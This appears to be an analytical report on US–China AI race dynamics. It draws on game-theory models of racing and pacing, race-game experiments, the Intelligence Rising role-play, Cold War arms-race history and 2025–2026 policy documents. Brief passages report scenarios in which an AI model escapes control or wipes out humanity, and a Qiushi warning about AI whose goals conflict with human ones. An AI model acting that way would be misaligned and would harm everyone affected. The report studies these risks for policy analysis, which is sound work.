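Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which firms go at full speed whatever happens, with pacing, in which they limit the growth of capabilities so that safety can keep up. Under pacing, two firms tied at the threshold rise with it at speed g, and a firm that is ahead may wait for its rival to catch up.

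Some invented figures show when pacing can last. Measure time in years, and let g = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β = 0.2 a year. If both pace, they develop at half the speed and their profits grow at 0.1 a year. Racing therefore brings extra growth of (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. In return the firms accept the effective hazard, λ_eff, which is the constant hazard that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the real and possibly rising one. Racing together is no better than pacing together if

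λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

which here means an effective hazard of at least 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster in a year.

This condition is the lower of two cut-offs. Meeting it makes pacing stable, but racing may be stable too. The upper cut-off, (1 − g)α, is 0.25 here and applies to a leader whose rival will never slow down. If that leader drops from full speed to g, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α without the benefit of a slower rival. When the effective hazard is above 0.25, the leader would still prefer to hold back for a while, so racing at all times is no longer stable.

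| Effective hazard per year | Is racing stable? | Is pacing stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Yes | No |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.25 | No | Yes |

In the middle region, the firms are in something like the trust game. Both would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down, because its rival might keep racing.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier, mainly because firms give up less growth while waiting for it. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.04 and from 0.25 to 0.1. The lower cut-off also falls if each firm's progress mostly cancels out the other's, because firms then gain little from racing together. With β at 0.4, it is only 0.05.

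Pacing also has to start early enough. If the leader is already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth while the risk of disaster continued. Firms in that position therefore keep racing, even under the pacing strategy.

### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Companies often use new models internally for some time before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by hiding a firm's capability from its rival for a fixed period. A firm that secretly returns to full speed can then build a lead before its rival responds. If g = 0.5 and progress stays hidden for six months, the firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed development. It keeps that lead even if its rival then starts to race.

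The threat that rivals will race in reply deters firms from cheating, but it weakens the longer progress stays hidden. With the same figures, a constant hazard, and firms that discount future profits at 30% a year, the longest tolerable delay is about four months if the hazard is 0.11, eight months if it is 0.12, and nearly two years if it is 0.15. Firms can sustain pacing regardless of the delay if the hazard is above the upper cut-off, but they can't sustain it even with full openness if the hazard is below the lower one.

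This result and Armstrong and colleagues' apparently opposite finding concern different kinds of situation. Teams that choose once can use information only to decide how many corners to cut, while firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to punish a rival that breaks a deal. Openness about how close a rival is to the goal could therefore be dangerous without an agreement but essential with one.

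The model describes firms that care only about profit, and the paper says only that the results "might also apply" to the United States and China. A government might find restraint easier, because it would count the deaths of its citizens as well as lost revenue. But it might also fear conquest, which the model doesn't capture because it assumes a rival's progress reduces profits by a steady percentage.

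### Models in which the race goes on

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) expect governments to keep accelerating until they share an understanding of the risks and have some way to coordinate. Their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to build general AI gets a payoff of A, the other gets B, and if either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss of c. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, where x is below one half.

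The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c, where c is the expected cost. If x = 0.1 and A − B = 1, this holds whenever c is below 0.4. When c is above that threshold, they are in a trust game, in which acceleration is still one of the stable outcomes. Whether they cooperate then depends on whether each can believe the other will.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, in any of which general AI might arrive. Until it does, the countries earn ordinary returns from the AI they already have. If general AI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, these returns matter most, and countries can sustain the slower pace if it brings higher returns than racing. As the chance of a breakthrough rises, the prize matters more. If the gain from racing alone exceeds the expected cost by 0.2, and the chance of general AI in each round is 10%, the slower pace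 has to return only about 0.02 more per round than racing alone would. If the chance is 50%, it has to return 0.2 more. So an agreement that holds while general AI looks distant could break down as it gets close.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a still gloomier result. Suppose, with invented figures, that deploying general AI costs a country 10, that the AI has an 85% chance of being safe, and that every country would lose 300 in a disaster. The expected loss from disaster is then 45. A country that deploys first gets 85% of the prize for being first, minus 45, minus 10. A country that lets its rival deploy gets −45. The 45 is in both sums, so it doesn't affect the choice, and deploying first is better whenever the prize is worth more than about 12.

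But a country that deploys comes out ahead only if the prize is worth more than about 65. If it is worth between 12 and 65, each country rushes to deploy even though it expects a net loss from doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens the range, which extends to about 188 if the disaster causes a loss of 1,000. On this account, accidents that fall short of catastrophe would not stop the race, since the winner would still take everything.

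Fear of disaster can even make a country move faster if it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If it believes its own system has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%, going first reduces the expected loss from disaster by 30 units. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the people most worried about AI could have the strongest reason to hurry.

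Tan considers two ways to discourage countries from deploying too early. A deployer could post a bond that it would forfeit if it released a system without a safety certificate, but to remove the problem entirely the bond would have to be twice the cost of a global disaster, which nobody could pay. Countries could also agree to share the prize. In the example with a disaster costing 300, the loser would have to receive 45% of the prize to remove the winner's incentive to deploy too early, but a winner that dominated the world could refuse to pay.

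*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes close to assuming that countries will race. It defines a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, on the reasoning that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while harm from misaligned AI lies in the future. The formula has no term for disaster, so any time a country spends on safety counts as a loss. This may describe how some officials think, but it can't show that they are right.

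### The assumptions that divide the models

| Model | Can one side reduce the danger by holding back alone? | Is mutual restraint stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | No | Yes, if the expected cost is high enough, but so is racing |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, if it still wins | Yes, and at a very high cost of catastrophe it is the only stable outcome |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, if it is the leader | Yes, above the lower cut-off |
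| Tan | No, because the rival deploys instead | No, unless liability or prize-sharing changes the payoffs |

All four models include a disaster that harms both sides. Their most important difference is what they assume happens if a country doesn't deploy. Tan assumes that its rival will deploy instead, with the same chance of disaster. If the rival would also wait, waiting would be worth 0 instead of −45, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the RAND model describes a choice made before a race begins, whereas his describes a race already under way.

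That seems a fair description of the last weeks of a close race, when both countries have a system ready and neither can check on the other. It fits much less well if the follower is a year behind, because the leader can then wait for months without losing. Tan accepts this, and expects that a country would go back to weighing the risk of disaster if it could verify that its rival was far from ready. But he also expects that a lagging country might rush out an unsafe system if it could see that its rival was about to finish. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar danger in too much information.

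The models also disagree about whether one careful country makes the world any safer. It does if the danger comes mainly from the most advanced system and the careful country is the one building it, but not if a careless follower can soon build something just as dangerous. None of the four models deals properly with that possibility. Roussel and colleagues, for example, end the game as soon as one country succeeds, though they acknowledge that in reality the loser might carry on.

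The size of the prize matters in all of these models, but a government can act only on how large it believes the prize is. A government that wrongly believes the winner will take everything has as much reason to race as one that believes this correctly.

### How people behave in race games

The models assume that players calculate correctly, which people under pressure often don't. Researchers have tested this with a simple race game between two companies. In each round, a company chooses safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development always gives a higher immediate payoff, but it adds to the risk that the company will lose everything at the end. The game lasts nine rounds on average, and the players don't know when it will stop.

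*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates what two purely self-interested players would do if each had to commit to one policy. Both choose constant unsafe development when it carries less than about a 52% risk of losing everything. Between 52% and 92%, both safe and unsafe play are stable, and above 92% only safe play is. The main experimental finding is that players take more risks after falling behind. This fits the Subversion world, in which the laggard gambles, and suggests that risk-taking depends on a player's position in the race as well as on the rules.

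*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had frontier language models play the same game. The models' policies were more extreme and less varied than people's, which would matter if governments came to rely on AI for strategic advice. In both experiments, though, a company that takes risks endangers only its own winnings, so the results don't show how people behave when one side's risk-taking could ruin everyone.

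Role-play exercises include that danger, though they are far less controlled. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, a game in which four teams play two governments and two technology companies trying to build radically transformative AI. Each turn, a team divides its research effort among technologies and takes up to two policy actions, such as imposing sanctions or proposing a treaty. The teams commit to their moves without knowing the others' choices, and may keep some moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

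*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Races usually developed. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments, but often neglected it in private. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to.

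Countries that were losing often turned to cyberattacks or military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, and in a few games they used nuclear weapons. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly to gain control of its chip factories. Good outcomes nearly always required rivals to coordinate. Some teams reached agreements, but deception was common and could wreck them. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often required guaranteeing each side's independence after the breakthrough, because a country that expected the winner to leave it alone had less reason to attack.

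This is weak evidence about real governments. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged its results and wrote up their impressions, but filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from circles already interested in AI risk, and Americans and Europeans usually played the Chinese side. People may also gamble more readily in the last turn of a game than they would with real lives at stake. Still, players who already worried about AI didn't show the extra caution one might expect from them.

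A game's rules also make some results more likely. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team cut off all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. Near the end, a team deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model wiped out humanity. As TIME points out, the rules assume that very powerful AI will come within a few years and will probably be dangerous. If either assumption is wrong, the outcome has little to do with the real world.

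Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that starting in 2022, officials held exercises in the White House Situation Room to play out the moves the United States and China might make as general AI approached. The details remain classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended.

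## How earlier technology races started and slowed down

Those exercises remain secret, but governments have opened most of their files on the atomic bomb and the Cold War missile build-up. Historians can therefore compare what each side believed about its rival with what the rival was doing, and those beliefs were often very inaccurate.

### The race against a German bomb

Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled the Nazis soon warned that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Germany did begin a uranium research programme in April 1939, months before President Roosevelt read Albert Einstein's letter warning of such a bomb, according to the US Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*.

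American fears of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". In *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, Wellerstein (2015) notes that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He assumed German physicists were as clever and as far along as his own, which also helped him argue for a faster American programme.

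Germany was scaling back its research at that time. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, it ordered an end to research that could not produce results before the war was over. The Army then handed its uranium project to a civilian research council. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, told a military delegation that he was sceptical about the feasibility of an atomic bomb. Germany then abandoned the idea, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. Its armaments minister, Albert Speer, put the money into V-2 rockets.

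In *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) put German spending on nuclear research at 10 million marks for the whole war, or about $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate. The American Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, and one of its uranium plants used nearly $8 million worth of electricity. Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never started a bomb project. The historian Mark Walker thinks German scientists did what they could with the resources they had, but he agrees that the state never paid for a large programme.

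By April 1945 the United States had been racing alone to build an atomic bomb for nearly three years, but the Allies were slow to find this out. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that Germany was not making progress toward a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any real possibility of a German bomb remained. That November, an Allied team searching captured laboratories found strong evidence that Germany had never got past research. The team seized most of the German uranium in April 1945.

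German journals had offered earlier clues. German physicists were still publishing hundreds of papers on other subjects, which left them little time to build a bomb. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain, read the journals and was reassured. But in 1944, after seeing a German paper that suggested ignorance of a crucial point, Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, warned that the ignorance might be feigned.

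The project continued because it now had other purposes. Japan was still fighting, and the workforce had reached about 125,000 by mid-1944. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, recalls in *Rotblat Account* that Groves said over dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat left that December, once it was clear Germany had no bomb, and Wellerstein says nobody else did. Some of Rotblat's colleagues wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would shorten the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use the bomb.

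### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested a missile able to reach the United States, and that October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. By December, American intelligence thought the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by mid-1960 or mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Later estimates were lower but still badly wrong. Parkinson and Potter's CIA history, *Closing the Missile Gap*, compares the official estimate of February 1960 and the Air Force's dissent with what the Soviets actually had.

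| Date | Actual number of Soviet launchers | Official estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. American analysts saw the test flights but could not search the whole country for launch sites. They reasoned, much as Groves had about Germany, that the Soviet Union might have deployed missiles even though they had found no evidence of it.

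Several people also had reasons to prefer the high numbers. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev bragged that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that what counted was that Americans believed it. Greg Thielmann, a former intelligence official, points out in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the Air Force benefited from a larger threat and that John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap in his 1960 election campaign. Officials also compared the number of missiles the Soviets could build with the number the United States planned to build, which made a gap almost certain to appear.

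In 1961, new intelligence, including photographs, settled the question of whether the Soviet Union led the United States in missiles. The September estimate, which the Office of the Historian has published, lowered the estimated Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, says in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Robert McNamara* that he learned within three weeks of taking office that the gap was in America's favour.

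The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The head of its bomber and missile command had wanted 10,000, and the Air Force chief of staff had cut that to 3,000. McNamara chose 1,000 based on how many missiles the Soviets could have in seven years, about the time it would take to build an American force. The Soviets built fewer than they could have, which left the United States with more than it needed. He believes this surplus provoked a huge Soviet build-up. That is one man's view of Soviet motives, decades later, but the build-up did happen. By 1972 the Soviet Union had 1,618 missile silos and the United States had 1,054. Better intelligence probably kept the United States from building thousands more missiles, but the race continued.

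*Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the bomb and the missile gap, concludes that both crash programmes were based on mistaken beliefs about the rival. That is easier to see now than in 1942, when nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb and underestimating Germany might have lost the war. Governments have underestimated rivals too. Houghton (2014) describes in *(W)Archives* how, at the end of the war, American intelligence agencies thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, Groves predicted it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought it would never happen. The Soviets tested one in August 1949. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) sensibly concludes that governments should put much more effort into finding out what rivals are doing, instead of assuming either the best or the worst.

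### Limits that satellites could check

In June 1967, at a summit in New Jersey, McNamara told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences were dangerous. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might strike first without fearing retaliation, so its rival would build more missiles to get past the defences. *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (National Security Archive, 2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" in a photo caption. In 1972 the Soviet government signed a treaty based on the same idea.

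The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 prohibited nationwide missile defences in the United States and the Soviet Union. Each country could defend two areas, its capital and one missile field, with at most 100 interceptors at each. An accompanying agreement froze the number of missile silos and capped submarine launch tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

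The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains that both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. Satellites were good enough because a missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no other use.

The freeze did not cover warheads, which satellites could not count inside a missile. The talks began in November 1969, a year late, and during the delay the United States successfully tested missiles that could each carry several warheads to separate targets. According to *SALT Treaties*, it was five years ahead of the Soviet Union in this technology. The negotiators did not restrict the new missiles, and the number of warheads kept rising although the number of launchers stayed the same.

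Nationwide missile defence is a good example of a tempting technology that governments held back. The United States and the Soviet Union could both have built far more interceptors than the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed, and a government that can protect its cities from nuclear attack has an obvious reason to try. The treaty restrained them, though doubts about the technology made it easier to sign. An attacker with several warheads on each missile could overwhelm the defences. The restraint lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in June 2002.

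### A ban that nobody could check

The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it to, and then destroyed its stocks. It probably gave up fairly little, because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Britain proposed a worldwide ban that would have covered research and provided for inspections. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions from the text, as Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

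A few months before, at the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership had approved a large expansion of its own programme. It grew to include 40 to 50 facilities, some of them in the agriculture and health ministries and in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Some plants were kept ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Western governments learned much more about the programme when the director of one institute defected in October 1989. American and British officials then raised it with Soviet leaders up to 15 times. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, and Russia did not admit to it until 1992.

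American deception may have contributed. After November 1969, a double agent passed on false messages that the United States was secretly continuing its germ warfare programme. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that a history co-written by Leitenberg linked this disinformation to a possible expansion of Soviet anthrax production. In his testimony two years later, Leitenberg concluded that the disinformation had not affected the decision to break the treaty.

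The United States and the Soviet Union signed limits on missiles and a ban on biological weapons within weeks of each other. The Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons ban, partly because nobody could check compliance. Breaking the missile limits could also have led the United States to abandon them, whereas the United States had already given up biological weapons on its own and seemed unlikely to start again. The Soviets therefore had little to lose by cheating on the ban unless someone caught them. The American decision to give up biological weapons had not persuaded them to do the same.

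### How far the comparison with general AI holds

The atomic bomb project and the missile build-up each began soon after a surprise, the discovery of fission and the launch of Sputnik, that showed what was possible but not how far the rival had got. Officials assumed the worst case they thought plausible. McNamara still defended that habit in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), six years after the missile gap had turned out to be false. Germany gave up on building a bomb because it would cost too much and come too late. The United States and the Soviet Union slowed their arms race only where they could agree on something to count.

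General AI could easily produce the same kind of mistake. An American official who sees a strong Chinese model has to guess what stronger models its developer is keeping secret, and Chinese officials have to guess the same about American developers. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, whereas nobody in Washington could test a Soviet missile. A mistaken belief that a rival is ahead should therefore be easier to correct when it concerns released models, but it might last for years when it concerns secret ones.

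Private companies also change who can stop a race. Governments paid for the bomb, the missiles and the biological weapons, so each government could end its own programme. AI companies have their own customers and investors, and would carry on even if both governments lost interest. They can also gain from exaggerating a foreign threat, as the Air Force did, in their case because it gives them a good argument against regulation.

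The 1972 missile agreements are a poor model for limiting AI because AI has so many civilian uses. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are often identical, so checking a limit would expose a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. In this respect AI is more like biology, where a weapons programme could hide among institutes that made vaccines or studied crops. A limit on AI might also deprive the public of better software or medical research, whereas giving up missile defence took away no product people were using.

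AI is also easier to copy than nuclear weapons were. Building a bomb took enormous factories even for countries that knew how, and most of the Manhattan Project's money and workers went into the plants that made uranium and plutonium. The Soviet Union needed four years after Hiroshima to build its own. The best open-weight AI models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could limit missile defences by themselves, but an agreement on AI between Washington and Beijing might not hold for long unless it also covered developers who were a year behind.

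The danger to the builder is the one difference that should make restraint easier. A missile endangers its owner mainly by provoking an enemy, but a government that lost control of its own AI could suffer even if it had no enemies. Governments have accepted such dangers before, though. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, yet the programme continued for over a decade. Soviet officials knew that anthrax kills, whereas officials today disagree about how likely they are to lose control of general AI, so the risk may restrain them less than it should.

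## Whether the United States and China are racing now

The American and Chinese governments have both published long plans for AI, so their aims are easier to study than those of the Soviet missile programme were. The plans may leave out a government's most important projects, but they show what officials have orders to work towards and what kinds of spending the government is willing to defend in public.

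### What the American government wants to win

The Trump administration says it is racing. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compares the contest to the space race. The race it describes is to build the "largest AI ecosystem" rather than general AI. The White House expects the country with the largest ecosystem, which includes chips, models and the software businesses build on them, to set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. A country could have the largest ecosystem without being first to build general AI, and could lose its lead the following year.

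The plan's introduction never mentions general AI. A later chapter comes closest when it says America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", but the same sentence also calls for leadership in applying them. The White House argues that slow adoption, in fields such as healthcare, may now hold AI back more than a shortage of good models.

Most of the plan is about helping private companies. Under the plan, agencies should repeal rules that hinder AI, speed up permits for data centres and power supplies, and consider a state's AI laws before giving it AI-related funding. Intelligence agencies should also collect more information about foreign frontier AI projects.

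Federal spending fits the same pattern. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which made the government a customer for frontier models. That November, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Neither the contracts nor the mission is an attempt to build general AI. The mission is meant to speed up scientific research by giving AI systems the national laboratories' data and supercomputers.

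AGI seems to influence American officials' thinking more than their spending. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) sums up American thinking as the belief that the first nation to reach true superintelligence "wins everything". *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (Trivium China, 2026) says the race to AGI has become a driving force of American technology policy. Congress has ordered a study of AGI, and one of its advisory commissions has recommended a crash programme, but there is no public sign that the government has started one.

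### China's adoption targets

China's government calls its main AI policy "AI Plus", meaning AI plus every other part of the economy. China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), set out the policy in August 2025 for six fields, including science, industry, consumer goods and public services. The target is for new smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. VandeHei reads the 2030 target as a plan to put AI into 90% of the economy, which goes further than the text. The policy sets no comparable target for general AI.

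Chinese leaders have kept to this policy since. In July 2026 the Communist Party's Politburo called for China to take AI Plus further, as 界面新闻 reported in *中共中央政治局：深入实施“人工智能+”行动，发展智能经济新形态* (2026). China's planning commission says AI's penetration rate in key industries is now above 80%, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), though that figure depends heavily on what counts as using AI. The commission's priorities for the next stage are mining, work at height and disaster response.

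China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, runs to 2030. In Euclera's English translation, it has a chapter on spreading AI through the economy but only one clause about "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The clause ends a sentence that also encourages work on AI agents, robots and swarms. The plan's list of research projects also includes building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", under brain science rather than AI.

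The planners also promise money through tax deductions for research, government purchases and a national venture capital fund. Officials said in March 2025 that the fund would draw in nearly 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) over 20 years for AI and several other technologies. For chips and other weak points in China's supply chains, the planners call for "unconventional measures". They are more hesitant about extremely large computing clusters, which a crash programme for general AI would probably need. The plan provides only for feasibility studies of these clusters, although the State Council had asked for faster work on the technology the year before.

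### Does Beijing want general AI?

Specialists disagree about how much the clause on general AI matters, partly because the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that can handle many kinds of request. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026), a newsletter on Chinese policy, warns that the term does not necessarily carry the connotations of "AGI" in English. Trivium China translates it as AGI and calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A commenter in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* objects that the phrase has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose" is the better translation.

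The People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, seems to have used 通用人工智能 in the stronger sense. In January 2026 it printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (彭 and 曾, 2026), a dialogue between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The two discussed 通用人工智能 alongside "super AI", which suggests that they meant more than a versatile chatbot.

Most evidence about the government itself suggests that Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through the economy. aisafetychina points out that the previous five-year plan treated AI chiefly as a field of frontier research, while the new one treats it chiefly as a way to raise productivity. The phrase "exploring pathways" also implies no timetable or confidence in any particular method. The planners also want to make compute cheaper for small companies, whereas a government in a hurry to build general AI would more likely give its scarce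 chips to one or two leading laboratories.

China also has domestic reasons to care about adoption. VandeHei notes that its population has shrunk for four straight years and that demand at home is weak. Robots and automated services could help an ageing country regardless of who builds general AI first. Chinese developers also compete along other lines partly because of constraints on their industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. If so, the emphasis on adoption may reflect what China can do with the chips it has, and could change if it had more.

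Fear of losing political control also gives China's leaders good reason to want AI they can supervise, and less reason to rush to build a system that might escape supervision. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, describes China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. VandeHei reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's main intelligence agency, warned publicly that AI could threaten "political security".

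The case that China is now pursuing general AI depends more on its companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as his company's goal in interviews since 2023. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that pursuing AGI was the company's first aim, and that September he called superintelligence the ultimate goal. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though Wu is clearly an exception.

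The state may share some of these aims. *China's Embodied AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that China is embracing AI in robots and drones both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. Some spending on factory robots would then also be spending on general AI, and budgets would not show how much. American analysts who look only for giant language models might also miss a Chinese attempt that took a different route.

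In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that has goals in conflict with human expectations and threatens human survival. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy whom jacquesthibs cites, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Anyone who worries about such an explosion presumably thinks very powerful AI is possible. But the article may express only the journal's view, and it did not call for slower development.

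The government's targets fit the first reading better, and the companies' ambitions fit the second. Both readings can be true, since Beijing can support companies that want to build general AI while caring mainly about the products they make along the way. More worryingly, foreign governments may take the companies' ambitions for state policy. An American official who translates 通用人工智能 as AGI and reads Wu's speeches could easily conclude that China has joined the race, even though it isn't clear that its government has.

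### Which decisions were reactions to the rival

Dates alone are poor evidence that one government was reacting to the other. The State Council issued its AI Plus policy less than five weeks after the American Action Plan, but the Chinese premier had already mentioned AI Plus in his annual report in early 2024, according to aisafetychina. Similarly, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, the model that convinced many Americans that China was a serious competitor. R1 cannot have caused the repeal, because Trump had promised it months earlier.

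American support for open-weight models was more likely a response. The Action Plan appeared six months after R1, which anyone could download. The White House argues in the plan that open models could become global standards and that America therefore needs leading ones "founded on American values". It also wants a federal agency to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

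The clearest example of one country reacting to the other concerns chips. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and China's government responded by pressing its AI companies to use domestic hardware. The USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from the commission that advises Congress on China, notes that Chinese leaders have not put the same pressure on companies over how they train their models. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) says that the plan is the first since the American controls began, but that China's official ambitions in high technology go back decades. The controls probably intensified an effort China was already making.

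Chinese policymakers also measure themselves against the United States. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), says that five years ago they mainly wanted to avoid falling too far behind. The newer commentary *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026) lists tests on which Chinese models have beaten American ones and concludes that the gap keeps narrowing.

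China's leaders avoid talking about a race. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called AI an engine of economic growth and said its development should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo, according to 新华社's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026). 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), published on the website of *Qiushi*, opposes countries that put their own security above that of others. Such statements are easy to make, and they suit a country that is behind and wants access to foreign technology. But they do show that Beijing, unlike Washington, is not publicly justifying haste by pointing to the prospect of its rival's victory.

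The strongest evidence of an American reaction comes from September 2026. Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar report in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (2026) that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind said on 12 September that they supported a coordinated slowdown of AI development. More than 1,000 AI researchers had recently signed a statement in favour of one. Trump dismissed the idea on 13 September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He added that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

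Another reason Trump gave was that unnamed "negative forces" were warning about things that would not happen. A president who doubts the dangers might refuse to slow down even if China had no AI industry, so Trump's refusal does not show how much China influenced his decision.

In November 2026, Trump said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). The amount of caution he would accept therefore depends on what China does, which is close to the definition of racing.

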